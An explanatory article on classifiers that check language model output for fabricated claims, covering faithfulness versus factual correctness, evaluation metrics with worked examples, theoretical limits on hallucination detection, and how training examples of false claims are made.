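# Classifiers that detect fabricated claims, and their use in checking language model output before it is shown

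## What does a verifier judge, and against what standard?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Most of what it writes is correct, but the errors read just as smoothly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Researchers usually call such an error a hallucination, although it has little in common with human hallucination. A plainer word is fabrication, meaning a plausible claim, produced by a language model, that is false or has no support.

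One way to keep fabrications from readers is to have a second program, the verifier, check the text that a language model, the generator, writes. The verifier can be a separate language model or a small classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) attached to the generator. When the verifier flags a passage, the system can delete it, rewrite it, or decline to answer (abstention). In a check-and-revise loop, the system drafts text, checks it, changes what the verifier flagged, and may check it again.

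Suppose a user supplies one line of source text, "The Eiffel Tower, in Paris, opened in 1889", and asks for a description of the tower. The generator writes, "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. It opened in 1899 and consists mostly of wrought iron." A claim is a statement that can be true or false. The second sentence makes two claims, the first wrong and the second right, so a single verdict on the whole sentence would be misleading. Many verifiers therefore check atomic claims, each stating a single fact. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, define these as minimal factual units that are objective and unambiguous.

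The answer about the tower contains three claims. The location is correct, and the source text, used here as the evidence, confirms it. The opening date is wrong, and the evidence contradicts it. The tower is made of wrought iron, as the answer says, but the evidence doesn't mention the material. A verifier should pass the location and flag the date. Whether it should also flag the wrought iron depends on the verifier's purpose.

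### Faithful to the evidence, or true of the world

A claim is faithful if the given evidence supports it, even when that evidence is wrong. A factually correct claim is true of the world, but the evidence may not mention it. The claim about wrought iron, for example, is factually correct but not faithful. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is, so checking faithfulness means checking entailment.

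An answer can be true but unfaithful to its source when the source is wrong. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers that Google was founded in 1998 when its source gives the year as 2001.

Much of the confusion in the field comes from using "hallucination" for both failures. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word's history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. It entered the field through machine translation, where it described output that had become detached from the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the meaning shifted towards "factually wrong".

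Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination rests on choices that researchers seldom spell out. These include the reference world, which is whatever fixes what counts as true, such as a document, a database or the state of a game. They also include how much of that world the model sees, if any, and a conflict policy that settles which source takes precedence when two disagree. Given those choices, each claim is true, false or unknown, and an answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. In their example, a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone working on summaries would mark this as a hallucination, because they take the passage as the reference world and let nothing override it. Someone working on general questions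 would not, because they check the reply against real-world facts.

The term "extrinsic hallucination" also has more than one definition. In the older usage, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source cannot confirm, whether or not it is true. The benchmark (a standard test set) HalluLens redefines an extrinsic hallucination as content unsupported by what the model should have seen in training. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), differences in scores across such benchmarks therefore partly reflect differences in definitions.

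### Two criteria and four cases

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the distinction into formal terms. Their setting is a question, a model's answer, and a short reference answer R that comes with the benchmark. Write R ⊨ c if the reference gives sufficient evidence for claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c if it contradicts c. A label of 1 means "hallucination". The criteria are then:

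- **Faithfulness:** the label is 1 if the answer contains some claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
- **Factual correctness:** the label is 1 if the answer contains some claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or which is specific enough to verify (a date, a name, a number) and is not true.

A reference can fail to entail a claim without contradicting it, but the faithfulness criterion treats both kinds of claim alike. Four cases arise for the question "What is the capital of France?" and the reference "Paris".

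| Case | Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer alone | "Paris" | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer, false addition | "Paris, founded in 1887" | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | "Lyon" | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer, true addition that the reference lacks | "Paris, the capital of France" | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the most important. The answer adds something harmless, but the one-word reference does not contain it, so a strict faithfulness check flags the answer. The same happens if the reference for the colour of a clear sky is "blue" and the model adds that the shade is cerulean. Such cases are not rare, because language models elaborate all the time and benchmark references are often a few words long. Valjakka and colleagues found that automated labellers frequently made this mistake. The reply "I am not sure" may be unhelpful, but it gets a 0 under factual correctness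 because it asserts nothing false.

Both criteria apply to whole answers, so one bad detail is enough for an answer to fail. The description of the Eiffel Tower gets a 1 under both because of its date. If the date were corrected to 1889, the description would still fail on faithfulness because it mentions wrought iron, but it would pass the other criterion.

The second criterion still depends partly on the reference, however, because its first clause counts any contradiction of the reference as a hallucination. This is safe only if the reference is right. With the mistaken source about Google's founding as the reference, the correct answer, 1998, gets a 1. The human annotators also had to judge what was "true" from sources, without direct access to the facts. They compared each answer with the reference first and turned to Wikipedia or a web search when they could not settle a claim from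 the reference.

Neither truth nor faithfulness to a source is the better criterion in general. In a summary of a contract or a set of medical notes, a true statement that isn't in the source can be a serious defect, and Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and for answers built on retrieved documents. For open questions with a short reference, faithfulness is usually the wrong target. A verifier that looks things up may be meant to test truth, but as Vazhentsev and colleagues point out, it actually tests faithfulness to whatever the search returned. If the search returns a wrong or irrelevant page, the verdict can be wrong too.

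Some claims can't be settled either way. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model claiming that Freedonia, a fictional country in a 1933 Marx Brothers film, has two million inhabitants. They class the claim as unknown and do not count it as a hallucination. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead label such claims "insufficient information" and count them all as hallucinated. Either choice is defensible. A cautious medical application might well prefer to treat these claims as hallucinations, though it would then flag some obscure truths.

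### Three families of verifier

Evidence-reading verifiers take a document and a claim and estimate whether the document supports the claim. One example is *MiniCheck* (2024), whose best model has 770 million parameters, far fewer than the leading language models. Probes are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probes of Obeso and colleagues use the generator's activations to score each token (a word or piece of a word) as the generator produces it. Prompted judges are general language models that are given a claim and instructed to assess it. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve of them.

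The families differ in what they read, which only partly determines the standard they apply. An evidence reader can test only faithfulness to the evidence it is given. Seo and colleagues tested faithfulness by giving their judges a document and asking whether a statement was attributable to it. The same models can also judge a claim from memory, without a document, and then they test factual correctness. Most probes aim at factual correctness too. They need not read the activations of the model that wrote the claim. The method of Vazhentsev and colleagues feeds a claim from any source, human or machine, through a language model and reads the resulting activations.

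### From a score to a decision

Verifiers usually output a score, often between 0 and 1, rather than a plain yes or no. A threshold then turns the score into a decision to flag or to pass. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the documentation for the machine learning library scikit-learn, treats scoring and deciding as separate problems. It compares scoring to estimating the chance of rain, and deciding to choosing whether to take an umbrella. Two people who agree on the forecast can still choose differently if one minds getting wet more.

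MiniCheck's scores run from 0 to 1, and its default threshold is 0.5. Its developers chose not to tune the threshold for each dataset because they wanted a system that would work on new material without adjustment. When a higher score means a claim is more likely to be a fabrication, raising the threshold makes the verifier flag fewer claims, so it wrongly flags fewer good ones but misses more fabrications. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect.

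### Measuring the errors

In what follows, "positive" means flagged as a fabrication, as a positive medical test means that the test has found the disease. A false positive is thus a good claim wrongly flagged, and a false negative is a fabrication that the verifier lets pass. Suppose a verifier checks 100 claims, of which 20 are fabrications:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 16 (true positives, TP) | 4 (false negatives, FN) | 20 |
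| Good claims | 8 (false positives, FP) | 72 (true negatives, TN) | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The common measures all come from these four counts:

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of fabrications that the verifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) = 16/20 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | Share of good claims that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) = 8/80 | 0.10 |
| Precision | Share of flagged claims that are fabrications | TP / (TP + FP) = 16/24 | 0.67 |
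| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 32/44 | 0.73 |
| Macro F1 | Average of the F1 for fabrications and the F1 for good claims | (0.727 + 0.923) / 2 | 0.83 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the shares judged correctly in each class | (16/20 + 72/80) / 2 | 0.85 |

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 0.88 here, but it is a poor measure when one class is much larger than the other. A verifier that passed every claim would reach 0.80 on the same data. Google's guidance for developers gives a more extreme example, in which only 1% of the items are positive and a classifier that never flags anything scores 99%. The verifier that passes every claim has a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as random guessing.

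Recall is calculated only from fabricated claims, and the false positive rate only from claims that are not fabricated. Precision uses both groups, so it depends on how common fabrications are and drops sharply when they are rare. Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling procedure (a language model with web search) on passages into which they had inserted known errors. It caught 729 of 904 errors, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Calculating its precision on ordinary text would also require knowing how common errors are in that text.

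F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does, so a verifier cannot get a good F1 through high recall alone. Scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* warns that macro F1 has two definitions. The table uses the average of the two classes' F1 values, as Seo and colleagues do. The other definition averages precision and recall over the classes first, then takes the harmonic mean of those averages. The two versions agree to two decimal places here, but they can differ on other data.

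All of these values hold for one threshold, whereas AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers every threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen fabrication gets a higher fabrication score than a randomly chosen good claim, with ties counting half. If two fabrications score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good claims score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the fabrication scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table of counts records only flags, not scores, so the AUROC calculated from it equals the balanced accuracy, 0.85. A high AUROC does not guarantee a good threshold, because it measures only how well the scores rank the claims.

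Published figures also need checking for which class is positive, because papers differ. Valjakka and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues use 1 for a hallucination, while MiniCheck uses 1 for a supported claim. Vazhentsev and colleagues use both conventions. Their method gives a true claim such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" a high score, say 0.98, but their evaluation labels hallucinated claims as 1. The choice can change precision, recall and F1 considerably. If "supported" were the positive class in the example above, the same 100 verdicts would give a recall of 0.90 instead of 0.80, a precision of 0.95 instead of 0.67, and an F1 of 0.92 instead of 0.73. Balanced accuracy and macro F1 would not change, because they treat the classes alike, and neither would AUROC, provided the scores are reversed along with the labels.

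## Is it easier to recognise a false claim than to avoid writing one?

A verifier is most useful when checking a claim is easier than getting it right. For example, confirming that two numbers are the factors of a third takes one multiplication, while finding them can take far longer. But without a record to consult, nobody can tell a stranger's real birthday from an invented one. Gutiérrez (2026) argues in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* that verification has no universal advantage over generation. Some false claims can be caught because they break the rules of arithmetic or contradict a cited source, but catching others takes essentially the same expertise as producing the right answer.

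Two theoretical results from 2025 treat the question more generally and seem to conflict. Kalai and colleagues show that generating valid text is, in a precise sense, at least as hard as classifying text as valid or not. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, by Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, studies a setting where a generator can always learn to write true statements, but a detector usually can't learn to tell whether a generator writes false ones.

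### The Is-It-Valid reduction

Kalai and colleagues use a reduction, which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another, to build a classifier from a generator. A generator with few errors would give a good classifier, so the generator must make errors wherever good classification is impossible.

Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text (pretraining) but have not had the later training that turns them into assistants. They divide a finite set of plausible strings into valid strings, V, and errors, E. The training text follows a probability distribution, p, which they assume gives no probability to errors. Real training text does contain errors, and they expect these to make the model err more. The model has its own distribution, p̂, over the same strings, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂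 gives to E.

The Is-It-Valid problem is a test with equal shares of two kinds of string. Half are valid strings drawn from p, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. The model can take this test without further training. Label a string x as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of the test that this rule gets wrong. Then, for any base model:

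err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures one aspect of calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Let A be the set of strings whose probability under the model is above the cut-off 1/|E|. Then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where p̂(A) is the probability of A under the model and p(A) is its probability under the training distribution.

Suppose, for example, that the training distribution mentions 1,000 people equally often and there is one fixed way of stating a birthday. Ignoring leap years, each person has one true birthday statement and 364 false ones. The model's training sample includes 800 of the birthdays. The model reproduces those correctly, and for each of the other 200 people it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates.

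| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, 1/\|E\| | 1/(1,000 × 364) | 1/364,000 |
| Probability of a learned birthday statement | 1/1,000 | above the cut-off |
| Probability of each guess about an unlearned birthday | 1/(1,000 × 365) | just below the cut-off |
| err_iiv | 200 true statements rejected, each 1/2,000 of the test | 0.100 |
| \|V\|/\|E\| | 1,000/364,000 | 0.003 |
| δ | \|0.8 − 0.8\| | 0 |
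| Lower bound on err | 2 × 0.100 − 0.003 − 0 | 0.197 |
| Actual err | 0.2 × 364/365 | 0.199 |

The bound is almost exact here, and it holds in general. Its factor of 2 comes from one of the two mistakes the classifier can make. The classifier wrongly accepts an error when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes an accepted error at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

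The classifier may also reject valid strings. Let B be the set of strings at or below the cut-off. Rejected valid strings add p(B)/2 to err_iiv, because valid strings make up half of the test. By the definition of δ, the model puts at least p(B) − δ of its probability on B. At most |V|/|E| of that can fall on valid strings, since there are |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

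Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the strings in A too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by the same constant and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one would reduce the training loss (the quantity that training minimises). Later training may not keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

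### Facts that appear only once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate the total probability of the facts missing from a training set, even though nobody can list them. In a random sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others.

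Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, for which no pattern links one answer to another. In their model, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the rest. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that occur exactly once in the training data with a real answer (as opposed to "I don't know"), divided by the number of training examples, N. Write |E_c| for the number of wrong answers to question c. With a probability of at least 99%, whatever algorithm trained the model:

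err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of the training examples are birthdays that occur only once, and there are 100 million examples, the bound for a calibrated model is about 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 0.18. With one million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 0.08. For very large training sets, the correction terms are almost zero. This is the basis for the paper's rule of thumb that a base model should fabricate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear once.

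The facts seen once matter because they indicate how many other facts the training data never mentioned. They are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, since it could memorise every one of them. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that memorises what it has seen, guesses evenly about the rest, and has an error rate of about sr. The bound therefore cannot be improved much for calibrated models and arbitrary facts.

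### What the bound leaves open

The bound implies that a calibrated generator with few errors is also a good Is-It-Valid classifier, but such a generator has the least need of a verifier. The bound does not guarantee a good classifier when the generator makes many errors. In the birthday example, the classifier rejects every date, right or wrong, for the 200 people missing from the training sample, so it scores 50% on them, the same as a coin toss. Gutiérrez likewise reads the result as conditional on its assumptions about the distributions involved, not as proof that generation is always harder.

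The errors in the test are also easier to detect than the ones a verifier has to catch in practice. Suppose a second model has learned the same 800 birthdays, but for each of the other 200 people it always states one particular wrong date. This model still gets about 90% of the Is-It-Valid test right. It rejects more than 99.9% of random errors, because its 200 wrong dates are a tiny part of the 364,000 errors from which the test draws. But if the same rule checked the model's own answers, it would pass all 200 fabrications, since the model gives each of them a high probability. For the model that guesses evenly, the rule would flag every guess. The two models have almost identical values of err_iiv, but as verifiers of their own output, the model that guesses evenly has a recall of 100% and the second model has a recall of zero.

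A model can also avoid errors by abstaining. If a third model states the 800 birthdays it has learned and otherwise writes "I don't know", it makes no errors. The inequality still holds because δ has risen to 0.2. The abstaining model puts all of its probability above the cut-off, while the training distribution puts only 0.8 there. The right-hand side falls just below zero, so the bound allows an error rate of zero. In an article accompanying the paper, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain when uncertain. They attribute the persistence of fabrications partly to how developers test models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

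Besides missing facts, Kalai and colleagues discuss errors from models that are too weak for a task, such as a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. When such a model completes "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", it uses only the words "out of" both times. It therefore cannot match "her mind" and "his mind" to the right sentences, and its error rate is at least one half. A verifier that reads the whole sentence would catch these errors easily. Kalai and colleagues also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and found one. A stronger verifier can correct errors like these, but it cannot correct a wrong birthday if the right one is missing from its own training data as well.

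### Detection as a game

Karbasi and colleagues build on a framework that E. Mark Gold proposed in 1967 for studying language learning. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) motivates that framework with the example of children, who hear many correct sentences and few examples of incorrect ones. A "language" in this theory is a set of strings. Karbasi and colleagues interpret each language as a possible world, and its strings as the statements that are true there.

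Their detection game has two players, an adversary and a detector, and a known list of possible worlds, L₁, L₂ and so on. It runs as follows:

1. The adversary secretly picks one world, K, as the true one, and a set G containing everything that the generator can output.
2. At each step the adversary reveals one statement from K. The order is up to the adversary, who may repeat statements but must reveal every member of K eventually.
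3. The detector can ask finitely many questions about whether a given statement belongs to a given world on the list, or to G. It then guesses whether G contains anything outside K.

The detector gets no feedback on its guesses. It succeeds "in the limit" if, after some finite number of steps, all its guesses are correct. A list of worlds allows detection if a single detector succeeds for every choice of K, G and order.

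In an example from Karbasi and colleagues, the statements are positive integers and Lᵢ contains the multiples of i. Suppose the true world is L₂, so the detector sees even numbers. A generator that outputs the multiples of 4 never hallucinates, because all of them are even. One that outputs the multiples of 3 hallucinates, because 3 is odd. Detection is possible for this list, although the paper mistakenly cites it as a case where it is impossible. The smallest number revealed so far will eventually be i, which identifies the true world, and the detector can then compare the generator's output with that world.

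Detection fails for a different list, made up of the set of all positive integers and every set that leaves out exactly one of them. Suppose the generator outputs every positive integer, so that it hallucinates only if the true world has a gap. The adversary reveals 1, 2, 3 and so on. At some point the detector must declare the generator sound, or it would fail in the world without gaps. The adversary then withholds the next number and carries on with the ones after it. Now the detector must at some point declare a hallucination, or it would fail in the world that lacks the withheld number. When it does, the adversary reveals that number and repeats the process with a later one. The adversary eventually reveals every positive integer, so the generator was sound all along, but the detector's verdict flips infinitely often because the numbers revealed so far never establish whether a missing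 number is false or has not come up yet.

### Why detection is as hard as identification

In Gold's original problem, called identification, the learner sees only examples from K and must eventually settle on which language K is. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a list of worlds allows detection in the limit exactly when it allows identification in the limit.

Turning an identifier into a detector is fairly easy. At step t, the detector takes the identifier's current guess about the true world and checks the first t statements in a fixed ordering of all statements. It declares a hallucination if the generator can output one of these statements and the guessed world doesn't contain it. The guess is eventually correct, and if the generator can output a false statement, the search eventually reaches it.

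To use a detector to identify the true world K, the learner keeps a list of candidate worlds that contain everything revealed so far. A candidate that lacks some true statement drops out once the adversary reveals that statement. A candidate that contains all of K and more never drops out this way, so the learner also runs the detector on each candidate as though it were a generator. The detector eventually flags any candidate that is too large, because its statements outside K count as hallucinations. The learner picks the earliest world on the list that has survived both checks.

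The equivalence matters because identification is hard. In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that identification is possible only if every world Lᵢ on the list has a "tell-tale", a finite subset of Lᵢ such that no world containing that subset is a proper subset of Lᵢ. For the multiples of i, the single number i is a tell-tale. In the list with gaps, the set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite subset of it also belongs to a world that leaves out some other number. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detection from true examples alone is impossible for most collections. "Most" is informal here. Every finite list of worlds meets Angluin's condition, but many natural infinite lists do not.

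The impossibility also concerns a verdict on a generator's entire output. For any single claim, success in the limit is trivial, because a rule can call the claim false until it appears among the true statements, and true from then on. This rule is eventually right about the claim, but because it only looks claims up in an incomplete record, it wrongly flags every true statement it has not yet seen.

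### Adding labelled false statements

In a second version of the game, the adversary goes through all statements, true and false, and labels each one. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection in the limit is then possible for every countable list of worlds, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their detector reports a hallucination if the generator can output any statement labelled "false" so far, and otherwise reports that the generator is sound. Any false statement the generator can output will eventually appear with its label, and the detector will then report a hallucination. If the generator can't output a false statement, the detector never reports one.

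Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with expert feedback. The support is limited because the detector in the proof does not generalise. It detects fabrication only once the list of labelled errors includes something that the generator would write. A trained verifier has to judge fabrications that were not in its training data, and the theorem does not show that it can. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels are required, what effect wrong labels have, and how much computation is needed.

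### Resolving the apparent conflict

In the same framework, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of infinite languages. From true examples alone, a generator can reach a point after which everything it writes is new and true. Detection from the same examples is usually impossible, so generation looks easier here, whereas Kalai and colleagues conclude that it is harder.

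The difference arises partly because the Is-It-Valid problem provides labelled examples of both valid strings and errors, while the detector in the first version of the game sees only true statements. With labelled errors, that detector's task becomes possible too. Even without labels, true examples sometimes reveal which statements are false. If each person has exactly one birthday, one true statement about someone's birthday rules out 364 others, whereas in the list of integers with gaps, a true statement rules out almost nothing.

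The other part is breadth, or how much of the truth the generator has to cover. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator only has to keep producing new true statements, and it can choose safe ones. In the earlier example of the list with gaps, it can output at step t a number larger than t and larger than any number revealed so far. If 57 is missing from the true list, the generator might output 57 early on, but it makes no errors after step 57, even though it never determines whether there is a gap. A base model in the analysis of Kalai and colleagues cannot limit itself to safe statements, because it has to match the distribution of its training text, which includes obscure birthdays.

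*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies generation with breadth, in which a generator must eventually be able to output every unseen true string and no false ones. For any list of languages that does not allow identification, no generator can achieve this from true examples alone, provided an algorithm can decide which strings the generator is able to output. Models that write one token at a time satisfy that condition. Allowing the generator to miss finitely many true strings does not help if its set of possible outputs must eventually stop changing. If the generator also receives labelled false examples, breadth becomes possible for every countable list.

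| Task | Examples | Requirement | Possible in the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation without breadth | True only | Keep writing new true statements | Always |
| Generation with breadth | True only | Be able to write every unseen true statement and nothing false | Only if identification is possible |
| Generation with breadth | True and false, labelled | The same | Always |
| Detection | True only | Decide whether the generator can write anything false | Only if identification is possible |
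| Detection | True and false, labelled | The same | Always |

"Always" here means for every countable list of languages, which must be infinite languages in the case of generation. If the generator has to cover the whole truth, generation is possible exactly when detection is, and labelled examples of errors make both possible. Generation is easier than detection only when the generator may leave out part of the truth. This agrees with the result of Kalai and colleagues, where a model can avoid the bound by writing "I don't know", but then it also covers less of the truth.

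### What carries over to trained verifiers

These theorems do not predict the accuracy of any real verifier. The detection game allows unlimited time and computation, and a detector may be wrong for any finite number of steps, whereas a real verifier must classify the claim it is given. The impossibility theorem also assumes training on true examples only, but developers usually train verifiers on false claims too, either collected from models or made for the purpose. The theory gives a reason to include false claims. The second birthday model suggests that the choice of false claims also matters, since a verifier can do well on random errors and still miss every error that a generator actually makes.

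The firmest lesson is that a classifier can do no better than chance on arbitrary facts that were absent from its training data. In proving their result on singletons, Kalai and colleagues observe that a trained model cannot depend on such missing answers, so a missing birthday can be treated as if it were chosen at random after training. If a classifier accepts a share s of the 365 possible dates for that person, it accepts the true date and a random false date with the same probability, s. On an equal mix of true and false statements, it is therefore wrong half the time, whatever s is. More parameters or longer reasoning would not change this, because the training data contains no information about the date.

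A verifier might still recognise that the generator is guessing, without knowing the right answer. If a generator picks random birthdays for people it has no information about, 364 out of 365 guesses are wrong, so a verifier that flagged them all would have high precision. The proof leaves open whether a verifier can detect that a person was absent from the training data, even though it can't tell that person's true birthday from a false one.

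Using a second model as the verifier doesn't remove the difficulty if both models were trained on the same text. Gutiérrez calls errors that a whole family of verifiers cannot detect "common-mode blind spots". If 20% of a generator's claims are false and a quarter of those fall in such a blind spot, then 5% of all its claims are false and go undetected, however many verifiers of that family one adds. Reducing that figure requires something those verifiers lack, such as another source of evidence or a formal check.

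*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) reaches a related conclusion, starting from a model of how a network's components combine their partial knowledge. Whether a claim is true depends on the world, not the model, so in the worst case nothing inside the model can establish it. But checking whether a body of evidence entails everything in an answer requires only the answer and the evidence. A verifier with an accurate register of births can therefore catch an invented birthday, even if the real one was in neither its training data nor the generator's.

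## Where do training examples of plausible fabrications come from?

A verifier that reads evidence learns from examples, each with a document, a claim, and a label for whether the document supports the claim. Supported claims are plentiful because most of what language models write is correct. Unsupported claims are harder to collect because someone has to find them by comparing each claim with its document. MiniCheck's developers labelled some examples by hand, which took about 100 seconds each. At that rate, one person would need about 390 hours to label 14,000 examples.

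Many developers therefore make up fabrications themselves. A verifier trained on these may learn to recognise how the developers made the false claims, and then miss the errors that language models make by themselves. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sorts test sets by how their errors were produced. Natural errors arise while a model does an ordinary task. Semi-natural errors are also a model's own, but researchers provoke them, for example by withholding the text needed to answer a question. Researchers create synthetic errors directly.

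### Four sources of labelled claims

The oldest method corrupts true sentences by rule. FactCC, a verifier for summaries that Wojciech Kryściński and colleagues published in 2020, was trained on sentences in which a program had swapped names or pronouns, or inserted a negation. Such a program could turn "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" into "The Eiffel Tower did not open in 1889". The method costs almost nothing and the labels are mostly right, but it produces only the kinds of error someone has written a rule for. *MiniCheck* points out that these rules imitated the mistakes of earlier summarisation models, and that a verifier trained on the resulting sentences may miss the new kinds of error large language models make.

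A language model can also write fabrications on request. HaluEval (2023) had a model generate false responses and then filtered the results. This costs little more than the model calls, and the errors are fluent and varied. But a model told to make mistakes may not make the same ones it makes when trying to be right. For this reason, MiniCheck left HaluEval out of its test data, calling such errors unnatural. Labels can also be wrong if the model ignores the instruction and writes something true.

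RAGTruth contains natural errors. "RAG" is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents found by a search. According to *LettuceDetect* (2025), which trained a verifier on it, RAGTruth has about 18,000 responses from three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and turning structured data into prose. Six models responded to every prompt. Human annotators marked the exact words that were wrong, gave reasons, and noted whether each error was obvious or subtle and whether it contradicted the source or added something baseless. *LUMINA* (2025) lists the six models as Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, so the errors are realistic for models of 2023 but not necessarily for current ones.

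The remaining option is to collect real outputs and have a stronger model label them. For the HalluRAG dataset, GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia sentences, three smaller models answered them using the article, and GPT-4o then labelled the answers. People verified the labels. The detector in *RAGognizer* (2026) learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the paper lists this reliance on automatic annotation as needing further study. A detector trained this way can learn the labeller's mistakes. For example, the search-assisted labeller of Obeso and colleagues missed about a fifth of the errors they had planted.

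| Source | Example | Cost | Realism | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption by rule | FactCC | Very low | Low, a few fixed kinds of error | Low |
| Fabrication on request | HaluEval | Low | Medium, fluent but deliberate | Depends on the filtering |
| Real errors marked by people | RAGTruth | High | High for the models and tasks included | Moderate, since people err and disagree |
| Real outputs labelled by a stronger model | HalluRAG | Medium | High | Depends on the labeller |

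Human labels are also imperfect. In a selection from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, Seo and colleagues judged about 7% of examples mislabelled and 9% ambiguous.

### Building a document around a claim

FactCC and HaluEval obtain bad examples by making a statement false. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a different approach, which is to leave the claim alone and change the evidence until it no longer supports the claim. One of its two methods, claim-to-document, starts from about 400 claims that people wrote for Wikipedia:

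1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences that support the fact together but not separately.
3. GPT-4 writes a short news article that includes all of these sentences but doesn't state what follows from them. The article and the claim form a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes another article from the same list with one sentence missing. If this breaks the support for a fact, the new article and the claim form an unsupported example.
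5. GPT-3.5 merges the facts into shorter claims, one for every possible combination. Each of these gets its own label for each article.

Step 4 often fails because the other sentences may still imply the fact. GPT-4 therefore checks whether the fact follows from the remaining sentence of its pair and the other facts in the claim. It did in 53% of cases, and the developers discarded those articles, which would otherwise have been wrongly labeled "unsupported". The check uses a few short statements instead of the full article because GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes on short texts.

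One of the paper's examples starts from the claim that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which had a capacity of 3,000. It contains two facts, the number of people and the capacity. In simplified form, the sentences behind the article are:

- **Number of people:** "The caravan that entered Mexico last month has more than 5,000 members." "The caravan has set up camp in the Tijuana Stadium."
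- **Capacity:** "The stadium used to hold 1,500 spectators." "A recent renovation doubled its capacity."

The article never mentions the number 3,000. To confirm the capacity, a verifier has to find both sentences and double 1,500. Leaving out one piece of information at a time gives these labels:

| Missing from the article | Whole claim | Over 5,000 people are staying there | The capacity is 3,000 |
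|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Size of the caravan | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |
| Original capacity | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| The renovation | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

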